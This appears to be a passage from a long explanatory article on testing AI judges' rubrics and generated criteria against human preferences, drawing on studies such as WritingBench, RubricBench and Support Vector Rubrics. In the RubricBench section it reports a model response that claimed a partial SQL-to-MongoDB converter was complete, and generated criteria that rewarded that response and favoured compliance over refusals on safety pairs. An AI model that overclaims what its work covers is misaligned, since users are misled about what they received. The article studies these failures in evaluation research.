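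Bagaria and colleagues recommend testing how much verdicts change when the rubric changes, checking the judge's reasons and using other measures alongside the rubric. The head teacher could move the decision in text B to the last paragraph and see whether the score for stating it early falls while the other scores stay about the same. The prompt needs a similar check, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares a judge's scores after harmless changes to the prompt, such as a typo, an extra line break or a paraphrase.

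Must-have criteria need these checks most. If a rubric has three of them, and the judge gets each one right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a letter that meets all three still has a 27% chance of scoring zero.

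## Testing scores against readers' preferences

Even if a judge applies every criterion correctly, the letter that parents like less could still score higher. To find out how often this happens, evaluators measure pairwise agreement between the rubric's scores and readers' choices.

### Setting up the test

Suppose an education authority wants to know whether generated criteria or its own static rubric is better at picking the letters parents prefer. It starts with a sample of real school letters about closures, trips, uniforms and so on, and gets at least two versions of each. One pair per letter is best. Four versions of one letter make six pairs, but a rubric that misjudges one version may get three of those pairs wrong, so they provide less evidence than six pairs from different letters would.

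The authority also has to decide which versions to pair. Random pairs test a rubric on the full range of letters, including bad ones. Pairs of similar quality test whether it helps a head teacher choose between two decent drafts, which is when people most need help. The results can be very different, so the authority should report them separately.

At least three parents then read each pair, in random order, without knowing who wrote the letters. They shouldn't see the criteria or the scores either, because a parent who has just read "Uses all the supplied figures" may start counting figures. The authority should keep every vote as well as the majority choice. If it knows how often two parents agree, it has some idea of how often to expect a judge to agree with a parent.

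A second model's scores can't replace readers' judgments. *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark of long writing tasks, compared five model judges with human experts. The judges' scores all correlated with one another at more than 0.5, but GLM-4's and GPT-4o's correlated very poorly with the experts' scores. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.67.

Next, the same judge scores every letter under each rubric, with nothing else in its prompt changed. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) uses this design to test edits to essay rubrics. Adding examples and context to rubrics with separate dimensions mostly improved GPT-4o's agreement with human markers, while removing examples from task-specific holistic rubrics improved it. Changing the judge along with the rubric could have hidden both effects.

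The judge should also score the letters once with no rubric. Otherwise, a win for the generated criteria might only mean that the static rubric made the judge worse. Since a generator writes a slightly different list each time, the authority should have it write several lists per task. If five sets of lists match the parents on 74%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 81% of pairs, the authority should report the average of 78% along with the range.

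Dhole and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the preferred text scores higher, so a tied score is a miss. Suppose a rubric scores the parents' choice higher than the other letter in 60 of 100 pairs, lower in 20 and the same in 20. Its accuracy is 60% by this strict rule, 70% if a tie counts as half correct and 75% if ties are left out. The strict rule lowers the accuracy of short checklists most because they tie so often, as the six-item checklist did on letters A and B. Parents may also want to call two letters equally good. The authority should settle how to count both kinds of tie before it sees any results.

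### How precise the percentage is

An agreement rate from a sample of pairs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the rate and n is the number of pairs. For 84% agreement on 300 pairs, this is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 300), or 0.021. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about four percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 80% and 88%. Halving the margin would take 1,200 pairs.

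When two rubrics score the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree affect the gap between them. Suppose the generated criteria are right and the static rubric wrong on 45 of the 300 pairs, and the reverse is true on 15. The generated criteria then lead by 30 pairs, or ten percentage points, with a standard error of √(45 + 15 − 30²/300) / 300, or 0.025. The margin of error is about five points, so the lead is probably real. If the split were 35 to 26, the lead would be three points with the same margin, and the rubrics might be equally good. Generated criteria also brought a gain of three points in the DeepResearch Bench test.

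These margins cover only the luck of the sample. They would be just as narrow if the authority had asked the wrong readers.

### WritingBench's three sets of criteria

The best-known test of this kind for long-form writing evaluated WritingBench's generated criteria. Wu and colleagues chose 300 tasks that covered all 100 of the benchmark's categories. For each task they drew two responses at random from different models, and five trained annotators with a background in linguistics chose the better response or called the two equal. Two judges then scored the responses with each of three sets of criteria, the generated ones and two static sets written by domain experts. One static set was the same for all tasks, and the other was tailored to each domain.

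| Criteria | Agreement with ChatGPT-4o as judge | Agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One static set for all tasks | 69% | 65% |
| A static set for each domain | 40% | 59% |
| Generated for each task | 79% | 87% |

These figures come from the first version of the paper, from March 2025. Its headline comparison is 83% for generated criteria against 65% and 59% for static ones, but the 83% came from the small judge that Wu and colleagues trained, and the other two figures came from Claude. With Claude as the judge throughout, the lead over the general static set is 22 points rather than 18. With ChatGPT-4o, it is ten points. In the conference version, the headline figures are 84% against 67% and 58%, and people had by then also reviewed the generated criteria.

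Leads of 10 and 22 points on 300 pairs are too large to be due to chance. The domain-specific criteria did worse than the general ones with both judges, which is strange because criteria written for legal or financial documents should suit those documents at least as well as general criteria do. On a simple choice between two texts, 40% would be worse than random guessing.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of their tasks and source materials, which is plausible if each set of criteria had to cover a whole domain. One of the benchmark's six broad domains is politics and law, where a criterion about citing statutes would suit a legal opinion but not a political speech. A general criterion such as "is clearly organised" would at least do no harm to either. This fits the votes in HelloBench, where people wanted criteria to vary more with the form of the writing than with its subject.

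The experts may also have cared about professional conventions that annotators trained in linguistics did not notice or value. Ties may have lowered the figures too. If an annotator calls two responses equal and the judge scores one slightly higher, a strict count treats that as a disagreement, and guessing among three answers would be right only a third of the time. But ties alone can't explain why the same domain criteria got 40% with one judge and 59% with the other. This 19-point gap is almost as large as Claude's gap between static and generated criteria, so a test with only one judge could have led to a quite different conclusion about the domain criteria.

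The random pairs probably made the test easier. The first version of WritingBench gave 16 models average scores from 4.97 to 8.55. If the pairs came evenly from those models, 37 of the 120 possible pairings would be between models whose averages differ by at least a point. Such easy pairs raise the agreement rate for any reasonable rubric.

Random pairs may favour generated criteria because a weak model is more likely to miss a word limit, ignore the source material or use the wrong format. Generated criteria restate those requirements, while a general static set may not mention them. This advantage disappears when both texts do what the request asked, as letters A and B largely do. Easy pairs alone don't explain why generated criteria beat static ones, since both should rank them correctly.

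The comparison also didn't include criteria written by people for each task, so the results don't show whether a model writes them better than a person would. Neither judge scored the responses without criteria, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from good generated criteria and how much from bad static ones. Both judges are models from 2024, and a stronger judge might benefit less from either kind of criteria.

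### Closely matched research reports

A newer study, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), fills one of those gaps and uses pairs that are much harder to choose between. It collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports. For each question, people and a model discarded reports with obvious factual errors, disorganised citations or shallow reasoning, and kept only the best two. At least three experts from a group of 16 then chose the report they preferred overall, and the majority decided.

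The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs, about 565, for testing, which gives a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. A general rubric written by people picked the preferred report 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. The table shows how four models did when they scored the reports directly and when they wrote criteria for each question.

| Model | Scores reports without criteria | Writes criteria for each question |
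|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 54.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.8% | 56.1% |

GPT-5's criteria beat the general rubric by 12 points, close to the ten-point lead in WritingBench with ChatGPT-4o. But GPT-5 did practically as well with no criteria at all, so the gap in this test came mainly from the general rubric making GPT-5's judgments worse. The static criteria in WritingBench could have had the same effect.

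The weaker models seem to gain more from generating criteria, up to 4.5 points for Qwen3-30B. Each model is the judge in the first column and generates the criteria in the second, so if a stronger model applied those criteria, some of the gain could come from the better judge.

All these rates are far below WritingBench's 79% and 87%, although GPT-5 is a much stronger model than either of WritingBench's judges. Much of the difference probably comes from how hard the pairs are. On the harder pairs in *RubricBench*, even people who had to follow generated criteria chose the preferred response only 61% of the time.

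Lv and colleagues' experts also often disagreed with each other. Two experts chose the same report from a pair 71.4% of the time, and all three did 57.8% of the time. Agreement was highest on law and regulation, with a kappa of 0.50, and lowest on the arts, at 0.35. So a rubric for stories would probably match readers' preferences less often than an equally good rubric for legal reports.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as the practical ceiling for a judge, but the real ceiling may be higher because they compare the judge with the majority of three experts, which is steadier than one expert's choice. Suppose each expert has about an 83% chance of picking the more popular report in every pair. Two experts would then agree on about 71% of pairs, but a judge that always picked the more popular report would match the majority on 92%. The ceiling would fall to about 71% only if the experts agreed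 completely on some pairs and split evenly on all the rest. The real ceiling is probably somewhere between 71% and 92%.

Training the generator on the experts' preferences brought its scores closer to their judgments. Qwen3-30B received a reward when its criteria gave the preferred report the higher score and a penalty when they didn't. Together with smaller rewards for format and for criteria that another model rated highly, this raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.7%. Rewarding it only for criteria that another model rated highly raised accuracy to 61.5%, so criteria can evidently look sensible and still miss part of what readers care about.

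The trained generator learned from the same group of experts whose choices it later had to predict. The result is useful for anyone who writes research reports for similar readers, but it doesn't show that the generator would write good criteria for a letter to parents.

### When a judge needs a checklist

GPT-5's results without criteria raise the possibility that a judge needs a rubric only for some texts. Furuhashi and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with generated checklists. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways:

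- a basic prompt for yes/no items tied to the request
- a version that also anticipates what a good answer would contain
- a list with half as many items as the basic one
- a list with one and a half times as many
- a list that GPT-4o criticised and then rewrote
- a list written with the prompt from TICK

Eight judges compared 885 pairs of responses from LLMBar, a set of mostly short instructions. Each judge first compared every pair ten times without a checklist, five times in each order. If it chose the same response all ten times, it kept that verdict. If its votes were divided enough, say seven to three, it compared the pair again with a checklist. The researchers tried several cut-offs for how divided the votes had to be before a judge used the checklist.

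This selective use of checklists produced a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of checklist method and judge. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three. The 48 tests reuse the same pairs, though, so the 20 significant results aren't independent. No checklist method was best for every judge.

For six of the eight judges, every checklist gave better accuracy than no checklist. For GPT-4o, however, the criticised and rewritten checklist gave worse accuracy than none. The gains for the small judges were slight, perhaps because a judge often applies the obvious requirements even without a checklist.

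Using checklists selectively had no significant benefit when the judges scored single responses from 1 to 5, but the test could easily have missed a small benefit. It used only 250 responses from InFoBench, and their human ratings were not very consistent, with correlations of 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. This inconsistency limits how closely a judge can match the ratings, whatever checklist it uses.

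Furuhashi and colleagues then removed items one at a time to see which ones made a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, agree less with the human verdicts. In the checklists that had worsened its LLMBar results, 42% of the items reduced agreement, most of them only slightly. The researchers read a sample of the harmful items from both datasets and found more than 85% of them reasonable. Many also matched items that people had written.

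The researchers take this as a sign that the human ratings were inconsistent. Another explanation is that a reasonable item can still get too much weight, like the one about the supplied figures in the head teacher's letter.

All the judges in this study were models from 2024 or early 2025. LLMBar is also very different from long-form writing. Its annotators agreed on more than 90% of pairs, and some pairs were designed to make the worse response attractive to a judge. A checklist can expose such tricks by directing the judge back to the instruction. It is less likely to help when both texts follow the instruction and readers simply prefer one.

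### Taking the rubric away from a newer judge

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models plan, draft and revise, provides the clearest recent evidence that a rubric can help. The researchers gave the judge, GPT-5.2, a rubric, a list of traits to assess, and a reference text, usually by a professional writer. To check the judge, 36 writing experts rated model responses to 200 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers paired the responses and counted how often the judge gave the higher score to the one the experts had rated higher. Then they removed one part of the judge's prompt at a time.

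| What the judge had | Filling a gap in a text | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing a whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| No list of traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| No reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Average agreement across the four tasks fell from 89.5% to 75% without the rubric and to 64% without the reference. Every figure in the table is an even number, which is consistent with 50 pairs per figure. If so, the margin of error is about eight points for the 92% and about 14 for the 56%, so small differences within the table mean little. The average drop from removing the rubric is too large to be due to chance, even with only 200 pairs.

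This seems to conflict with Lv and colleagues' finding that a general rubric was useless, but the two studies used different rubrics and different pairs. Feng and colleagues wrote a separate judging prompt for each of the four tasks and always used their rubric with a reference. They didn't test the rubric against generated criteria, so the result supports using a rubric but doesn't show which kind is best.

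A recent judge that had a rubric and a list of traits, but no reference, picked the better of two whole texts 56% of the time, little better than chance. The reference mattered most for writing a whole text, where it is furthest from being the right answer, and least for filling a gap, where it is closest. GPT-5.2 may have used the reference more as an example of how good the writing could be than as an answer key. The judge in DeepResearch Bench also needed a reference to tell better reports from worse ones.

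A head teacher could therefore get more from showing the judge one good letter from another school than from adding five criteria. The judge may then favour letters that resemble the example. The authority could check for this by testing the judge with two good examples that take different approaches and seeing whether it still picks the same letters.

### Asking experts to approve the scores

Some researchers validate a rubric by showing people the judge's verdicts and asking whether they agree. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three AI judges score 100 responses, half creative writing and half reports. Three experts then reviewed the scores and the judges' reasons, and counted an evaluation as correct if they accepted both. They accepted an average of 90.3% of the evaluations, with 90% for GPT-5, 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

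The 90.3% is higher than any result in WritingBench, but it comes from an easier test. The experts didn't have to choose or score anything before they saw the judge's answer. Someone who would have given a story a 5 for originality may well accept a 7 that comes with a fluent explanation. The experts also didn't compare two responses, so the 90.3% doesn't show how often the rubric would pick the text that readers prefer.

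The experts seem to have been fairly tolerant, since they accepted about nine in ten evaluations from each judge even though the judges scored the same responses differently. On the criteria generated for each request, GPT-5's scores averaged 0.82 out of 1 and Gemini's averaged 0.89. Both judges can be roughly right, but such high acceptance rates for both can't show which one's scores are closer to readers' judgments.

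Having experts review scores is still an easy way to catch obvious mistakes, such as a judge that misses a paragraph or invents a quotation. Researchers can test how informative the experts' approval is by including some evaluations with wrong scores, such as a 4 where the judge gave an 8, and reasons written to match. If the experts accept most of those too, a 90% approval rate is very weak evidence that the rubric is good.

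## Testing generated criteria against criteria people write

When a judge using a generated rubric picks the text that people like less, the fault may lie in the criteria or in how the judge applies them. To separate the two, researchers have people write criteria for the same tasks and then run two tests. One compares the generated list with the human list, item by item. The other gives the same judge each list in turn and measures how often it picks the text that people prefer. The results can differ because a judge may pick the preferred text using criteria that are very different from the human ones.

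### Matching the lists item by item

Suppose an experienced head teacher writes five criteria for the music letter and a model writes ten. Three of the model's criteria match human ones. Two of those three ask whether the opening announces the closure, so they match the same human criterion, and the model has recovered only two of the five. Three measures describe the result:

recall = human criteria recovered / all human criteria = 2/5 = 40%

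unmatched share = generated criteria that match no human one / all generated criteria = 7/10 = 70%

F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.34

F1 combines recall with precision, as in ExpertLongBench. Precision here is 30%, which is 1 minus the unmatched share. *RubricBench* uses all three measures but calls the unmatched share the "hallucination rate". That name is misleading because an unmatched criterion can still be sensible. "Tells parents whom to contact with questions" is a reasonable criterion even if the head teacher didn't think of it.

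The numbers depend heavily on what counts as a match. In *RubricBench*, two criteria match only if they test the same requirement and the generated one isn't much broader or vaguer, so "Is the letter sympathetic?" would not match "Does the letter name something that pupils will lose?". The model Qwen3-30B judged the matches and agreed with experts on 79% of a sample of 200. If the model and the experts each left about 70% of the criteria unmatched, they would agree 58% of the time by chance. The kappa would then be only 0.5, so small differences in these measures mean little.

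### How RubricBench chose its pairs and criteria

*RubricBench*, from March 2026, has 1,147 pairs of responses taken from earlier collections in which people had already chosen the better response. The researchers wanted hard cases, so they kept a pair only if it met at least one of these conditions:

- The request had several requirements, some of them unstated. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents has to avoid jargon, even if the request doesn't mention it.
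- The worse response looked better. It was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted, or more confident in tone.
- The choice depended on the reasoning behind an answer, and model judges made at least two errors in assessing it.

Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer merged their lists, kept only the criteria that both supported, and removed overlaps. The team tried some of the lists on other responses. Most of the final lists had four to six criteria.

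The researchers then compared these lists with the output of five published methods for generating criteria.

| Method | Average number of criteria | Recall | Unmatched share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26% | 74% | 0.25 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35% | 54% | 0.38 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40% | 76% | 0.28 |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 48% | 73% | 0.32 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 54% | 69% | 0.38 |

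Even the best method missed nearly half of the human criteria. Long lists recovered more, but about seven in ten of their items matched no human criterion. CheckEval may have had the highest recall because people choose the broad qualities that its model turns into questions. RocketEval got the same F1 with less than a third as many criteria, so it would take much less work to apply.

### Swapping the lists under one judge

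In the other test, the researchers kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only the criteria. Each model judged the pairs with no criteria, with criteria it had generated itself, and with criteria written by people. The table shows how often each model picked the response that people preferred.

| Judge | No criteria | Generated criteria | Human criteria | Gain from human over generated |
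|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

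Criteria written by people improved every judge's performance by 22 to 28 points more than generated criteria did, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Generated criteria helped DeepSeek-V3.2 a lot, but they added less than five points for the five judges that did best without criteria. GPT-5 likewise gained almost nothing from criteria it had generated itself when it judged research reports.

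Weak judges can't explain the gap, because people also did worse with generated criteria. In a sample of 100 pairs, two annotators picked the preferred response 92% of the time when they followed the human criteria and 61% of the time when they followed criteria from Gemini.

Using more computing also did little to improve accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 generated lists instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their lists changed accuracy by a percentage point or less. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human-written criteria picked at random from each list, and 85.3% with up to eight.

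Later attempts at refinement have done a little better. *Rubricon* revises its lists by checking how they score sample responses, and removes criteria that a weak model meets more often than a strong one. Two rounds of revision raised the average correlation between its scores and those based on experts' criteria from 0.36 to 0.43 across professional, consumer and health tasks. On the pairs from *RubricBench*, though, its criteria gave the preferred response the higher score only 59.8% of the time. That figure excludes pairs with scores within 0.10 of each other, which are probably the hardest to judge.

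The same test included the generator that Lv and colleagues had trained on experts' preferences between research reports. It scored only 52.9%, so this training doesn't seem to carry over to other tasks.

### Requests that a good writer would question

One pair of responses in *RubricBench* shows how generated criteria can reverse a verdict. A user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL database query into the format used by MongoDB. No short program can handle every case. One response gave a partial converter but claimed it was complete. The other explained the problem and covered a stated subset of queries.

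The human criteria required the response to state that full coverage was unrealistic, say which queries it supported, and provide code for those. The generated criteria assumed full coverage and required a particular software library and design pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned. People preferred the honest response, but the one with the false claim scored higher on the generated criteria.

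In another case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. One response was a request for the rate, and the other gave an answer based on an assumed rate of 3%. The generated criteria checked the arithmetic, so they favored the second response.

Criteria generated for writing tasks can also simply repeat the request. If a head teacher asks for a letter promising that no pupil will lose out, a generator may well make "Promises that no pupil will lose out" its first criterion, whereas a careful writer would ask whether the promise is true.

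This problem is most extreme with harmful requests. On the safety pairs, where the better response is often a refusal, Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred response 25% to 29% of the time with generated criteria, far worse than guessing. With human criteria, it was right about 90% of the time. A list of things to include will naturally favour a response that complies over one that refuses.

### Mistakes that judges make with good criteria

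Even with human-written criteria, the best judges in the swap test were wrong on about 15% of pairs. Some of these errors may reflect debatable preferences, but the researchers also found judges misusing the criteria in four ways.

- **Trading away a requirement.** One list required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that a response failed this, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.
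- **Counting instead of weighing.** Another list required a real quarterback from the NFL, the American football league, in a screenplay. Neither response met this, so the judge picked the one that met more of the other criteria.
- **Adding a criterion.** Two responses about drinking water met every item on the list. The judge broke the tie with a standard of its own.
- **Refusing to reject.** In the database case, a judge comparing two inadequate programs chose the one that compiled, although it left out the conversion that the user needed.

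The first three errors have a lot to do with how the researchers used the lists. The judge had yes/no criteria but no numerical weights or rule for ties, and it chose the winner itself. A program that applies must-have criteria and adds up the remaining scores would prevent the judge from letting other strengths outweigh a requirement or inventing a tie-breaker. Someone would still have to decide which criteria are essential.

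### How far the result applies to long-form writing

The gap in *RubricBench* is strong evidence that models often leave out important criteria on hard tasks. It's weaker evidence about ordinary writing tasks, partly because the researchers chose pairs that would mislead a judge. This selection explains why two judges did worse than guessing when they had no criteria. Judgments based on generated criteria matched people's judgments far more often on WritingBench's random pairs.

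But generated criteria can also lower scores on less selective tests. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without criteria and 78.5% with criteria it had generated, across three general preference benchmarks covering conversation, reasoning, safety and instructions. Misleading pairs therefore can't be the only reason generated criteria lower scores. The comparison included no human criteria, so it doesn't show whether those would have done better.

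The pairs also contain little long-form writing. General chat makes up 36.5% of them, coding 23.9%, and science and mathematics 23.8%. The rest test safety or the ability to follow instructions. The researchers acknowledge that yes/no criteria may miss differences of degree in creative writing, so even the lists people wrote may work less well for a story than for code.

*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write expert reports, provides some evidence from longer texts. Experts gave two ratings to each of 45 reports, and five model judges scored the same reports with increasingly detailed instructions. Agreement between the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) fell from 0.46 with no rubric to 0.32 with broad dimensions, and was 0.33 when detailed criteria were added. The judges' scores correlated most strongly with the experts' ratings when the instructions included expert guidance specific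 to each task. The test didn't include guidance written by a model, so it supports using expert knowledge but doesn't show whether a model could supply it.

The high unmatched shares should be interpreted with particular caution. In *RubricBench*, a model rated how necessary each criterion was, from 1 for irrelevant to 5 for essential. Generated criteria averaged 3.68 and human ones 3.83. Only 18% of the generated criteria got the lowest rating, compared with 10% of the human ones, so most unmatched criteria were probably reasonable, at least judging by that model's ratings. A match doesn't make a criterion useful either, since Furuhashi and colleagues found that many of the items that made a judge less accurate resembled human ones.

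*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that generates criteria for financial research. For 45 questions, three analysts compared the generated lists with experts' lists without knowing which was which, and each analyst preferred the generated lists overall. Some of the experts' lists contained errors, and those in one benchmark required many facts that the question hadn't asked for.

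The analysts worked in-house for the project, so they may have shared its designers' standards. The system also involves much more than a single prompt. Experts write general guidance, one model researches the correct figures, and another checks them. The result shows that generated criteria can be good enough for professionals to prefer, but it doesn't show that a head teacher would get such criteria from an ordinary chatbot.

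Lee, Yun and colleagues also found that a generator with high recall can still score inaccurately. When they counted a criterion as matched if it covered the same point, even without the correct figures, a generator called Qworld recovered more of the experts' criteria than their own system did. Yet of the six generators they tested, Qworld's scores agreed least with the experts' on all three benchmarks. A criterion such as "States the company's debt ratio" covers the right point but lets a wrong ratio pass. For the music letter, "Gives the closing date" would likewise let a wrong date pass unless the criterion included the correct one.

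Recall and the unmatched share are therefore most useful for finding criteria that someone should look at. Swapping the lists gives better evidence of whether those criteria matter to readers, as long as the pairs resemble the texts the rubric will grade.

### Whether models mean the same thing by a criterion

Broad criteria written by models look much more like human-written criteria than narrow ones do. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) presents GER-Eval, a test in which models write a rubric and then apply it. Five models from 2024 wrote criteria for four kinds of text: chatbot answers, replies in a conversation, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each list applied to a whole kind of text, so it was closer to a static rubric than to criteria for one task.

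The researchers measured the share of distinct generated criteria that matched a criterion written by a person. Averaged over the five models and over prompts with and without examples, the share was about 87% for chatbot answers, 86% for conversation, 68% for biomedical summaries and 55% for news summaries. Results for individual models varied widely. For news summaries, GPT-4o-mini's share was 40% without examples and 20% with them.

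These shares are mostly far above the 24% to 46% of generated criteria that matched in *RubricBench*, but the two tests require different things of a model. A model that lists "coherence" and "relevance" will match many human rubrics for summaries, but it's much harder to guess that a particular group of parents wants to know about loaned instruments. Siro and colleagues' measure is also a kind of precision, so a model could score 100% while missing several human criteria.

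Siro and colleagues tested whether different models score alike when given the same criteria, by having several models apply criteria written by GPT-4o and by Llama 3.3. On conversational replies, the models agreed well when they used Llama's criteria, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 to 0.81. With GPT-4o's criteria, alpha ranged from 0.39 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On biomedical summaries, alpha was between −0.11 and 0.18 for every criterion from either model, which is little or no better than chance.

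The poor result on biomedical summaries may be due to the models' lack of knowledge rather than to the criteria. Even when the models used human criteria for those summaries, their scores correlated with human scores at no more than 0.30, compared with about 0.8 for conversational replies. Before using one model's criteria with another model as the judge, an evaluator should therefore test both on texts of the same kind that people have already scored, since agreement on what makes a reply engaging is weak evidence of agreement on a technical report.

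### Learning criteria from people's choices

*Support Vector Rubrics* narrows the gap by learning criteria from pairs of texts, rather than having a model generate them without examples. A model is given two responses to the same request, along with which one people preferred, and writes two to six criteria that the preferred response meets better. The system removes near-duplicates and stores the rest in a bank of about 1,000 criteria.

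The system then learns how important each criterion is and which kinds of request it suits. It looks for pairs it still gets wrong or only just gets right, and has a model write a plausible but worse alternative to each preferred response. The system draws new criteria from these hard cases and drops old ones it rarely needs. It repeats the process over three rounds.

For a new request, the system picks six criteria from the bank before it sees any response. The judge compares the responses on each criterion, and a weighted sum decides the winner:

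margin = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆z₆

Here w is a criterion's importance for this request, and z is the difference between the two texts on that criterion. z is 1 if only text B passes, −1 if only text A passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. It then moves by 0.25 towards whichever text the judge rates better on the criterion.

Suppose the two most important criteria for the music letter are stating the decision first (importance 0.6) and supporting it with figures (importance 0.4). Only B passes the first criterion, which therefore contributes 0.6 × 1.25, or 0.75. Both pass the second, but A does better, so that criterion contributes 0.4 × −0.25, or −0.10. The margin is 0.65 in B's favour. A's extra figures reduce B's margin, but they no longer cancel out A's late announcement of the decision.

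With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the system picked the preferred response in 82.8% of *RubricBench* pairs, compared with 83.1% using criteria written by people and 59.0% using ordinary generated criteria. Four other judges using the bank had accuracies between 77% and 82%.

Although the two sets of criteria were only 0.3 points apart overall, they led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs. The learned criteria were right on 152 of those pairs and the human ones on 155. Because they disagreed so often, the margin of error on the overall gap is about three points.

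The learned criteria did worse on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%. Only 33 criteria in the bank concerned safety, probably because few training pairs involved a refusal. The gap is about seven pairs out of 80, so its exact size is uncertain.

The disagreements show what each approach misses. When the task was to write a light novel, a popular style of Japanese fiction, the verdict under the human criteria depended on whether the story named a particular breakfast item. The learned criteria favoured the more coherent story, which people had preferred. But when a user asked for a polished version of a personal introduction, the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the finished text. The bank had no criterion for whether the response had done what the user asked.

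Accuracy depended heavily on the weights. Giving the six chosen criteria equal weight cut it from 82.8% to 64.3%, whereas using only the most important one still gave 81.5%. Elsewhere, changing weights has usually made little difference. Surprisingly, one criterion from a general bank could nearly match a list a person wrote for the request.

The improvement may have come from the system learning a pattern in these particular pairs, such as a preference for the shorter response. It trained on 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, which also supplied pairs for *RubricBench*. The researchers removed training examples that shared long strings of words with the test, but similar requests and annotators may remain. On the three general benchmarks, the system averaged 87.2%, practically the same as the judge without criteria. A test on texts from a new source, chosen without regard to length or formatting,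 would show how much of the improvement carries over.

The approach doesn't need people to write criteria, but it does need them to compare many pairs of texts. An education authority is unlikely to have tens of thousands of pairs of letters that parents have compared. It could try the existing bank first, but should check the results against a few hundred local choices before relying on it.

### Borrowing criteria from similar tasks

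A generator can also use criteria that people wrote for other tasks. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) searches a collection for requests similar to the new one and shows the generator the criteria people wrote for them before it writes its own list. For example, criteria for an authority's letter about closing a swimming pool might include "Explains what happens to lessons that families have already paid for". A generator that is shown this criterion is more likely to write one about the loaned instruments.

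The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-14B on 300 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria. They gave the generator either no examples, 20 random examples, or 20 examples from similar questions. A judge scored responses with each generated list, and the researchers correlated those scores with scores from the physicians' lists. The correlation was 0.43 without examples, 0.47 with random ones and 0.55 with similar ones. About a third of the improvement therefore came from having any examples, and the rest from having relevant ones.

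Matching the lists gave a similar result. The share of physicians' criteria that the generator missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of its own criteria that matched nothing fell from 56% to 42%. Dhole and Agichtein counted two criteria as matched if their similarity score was at least 0.2 out of 1. *RubricBench* uses a different, strict rule, so the percentages aren't comparable.

The lists also became more repetitive, as the share of overlapping pairs of criteria rose from 13% to 17%. In one example, a woman was in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit. The generated list rewarded advice to transfer her if complications arose and separately penalised omitting it, so a response without that advice would both miss the reward and take the penalty.

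The method also helped a little on ResearchRubrics, which is closer to long-form writing. A model judge rated how similar the generated and human criteria were, and the combined score rose from 0.51 without examples to 0.58 with criteria from similar questions. Random examples gave 0.50, so the relevance of the examples seems to matter more there. The researchers didn't test whether criteria generated with examples better predict which reports readers prefer.

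The method requires human-written criteria for tasks like the new one, but not human comparisons of texts. The ResearchRubrics test used only about 100 questions. For an education authority, writing criteria for a few dozen common letters would be much more practical than collecting thousands of parents' choices. However, any mistakes in those criteria would carry over. If they omitted loaned property, for example, the generator would have to produce that criterion without a human-written example.

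## Testing a rubric against expert writing and under training

Published writing provides another check on a rubric, without requiring anyone to write criteria or compare texts. If a model's imitation scores higher on the rubric than a good writer's original, either the rubric is wrong or the imitation is better. A harder check is to train a model on the rubric's scores and see whether its writing improves.

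### Taking a section out of a good paper

Li, Jin and colleagues ran the first check at Meta and reported it in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a well-written computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. The model could read the rest of the paper, so it had most of the facts it needed. A judge then compared the replacement with the original.

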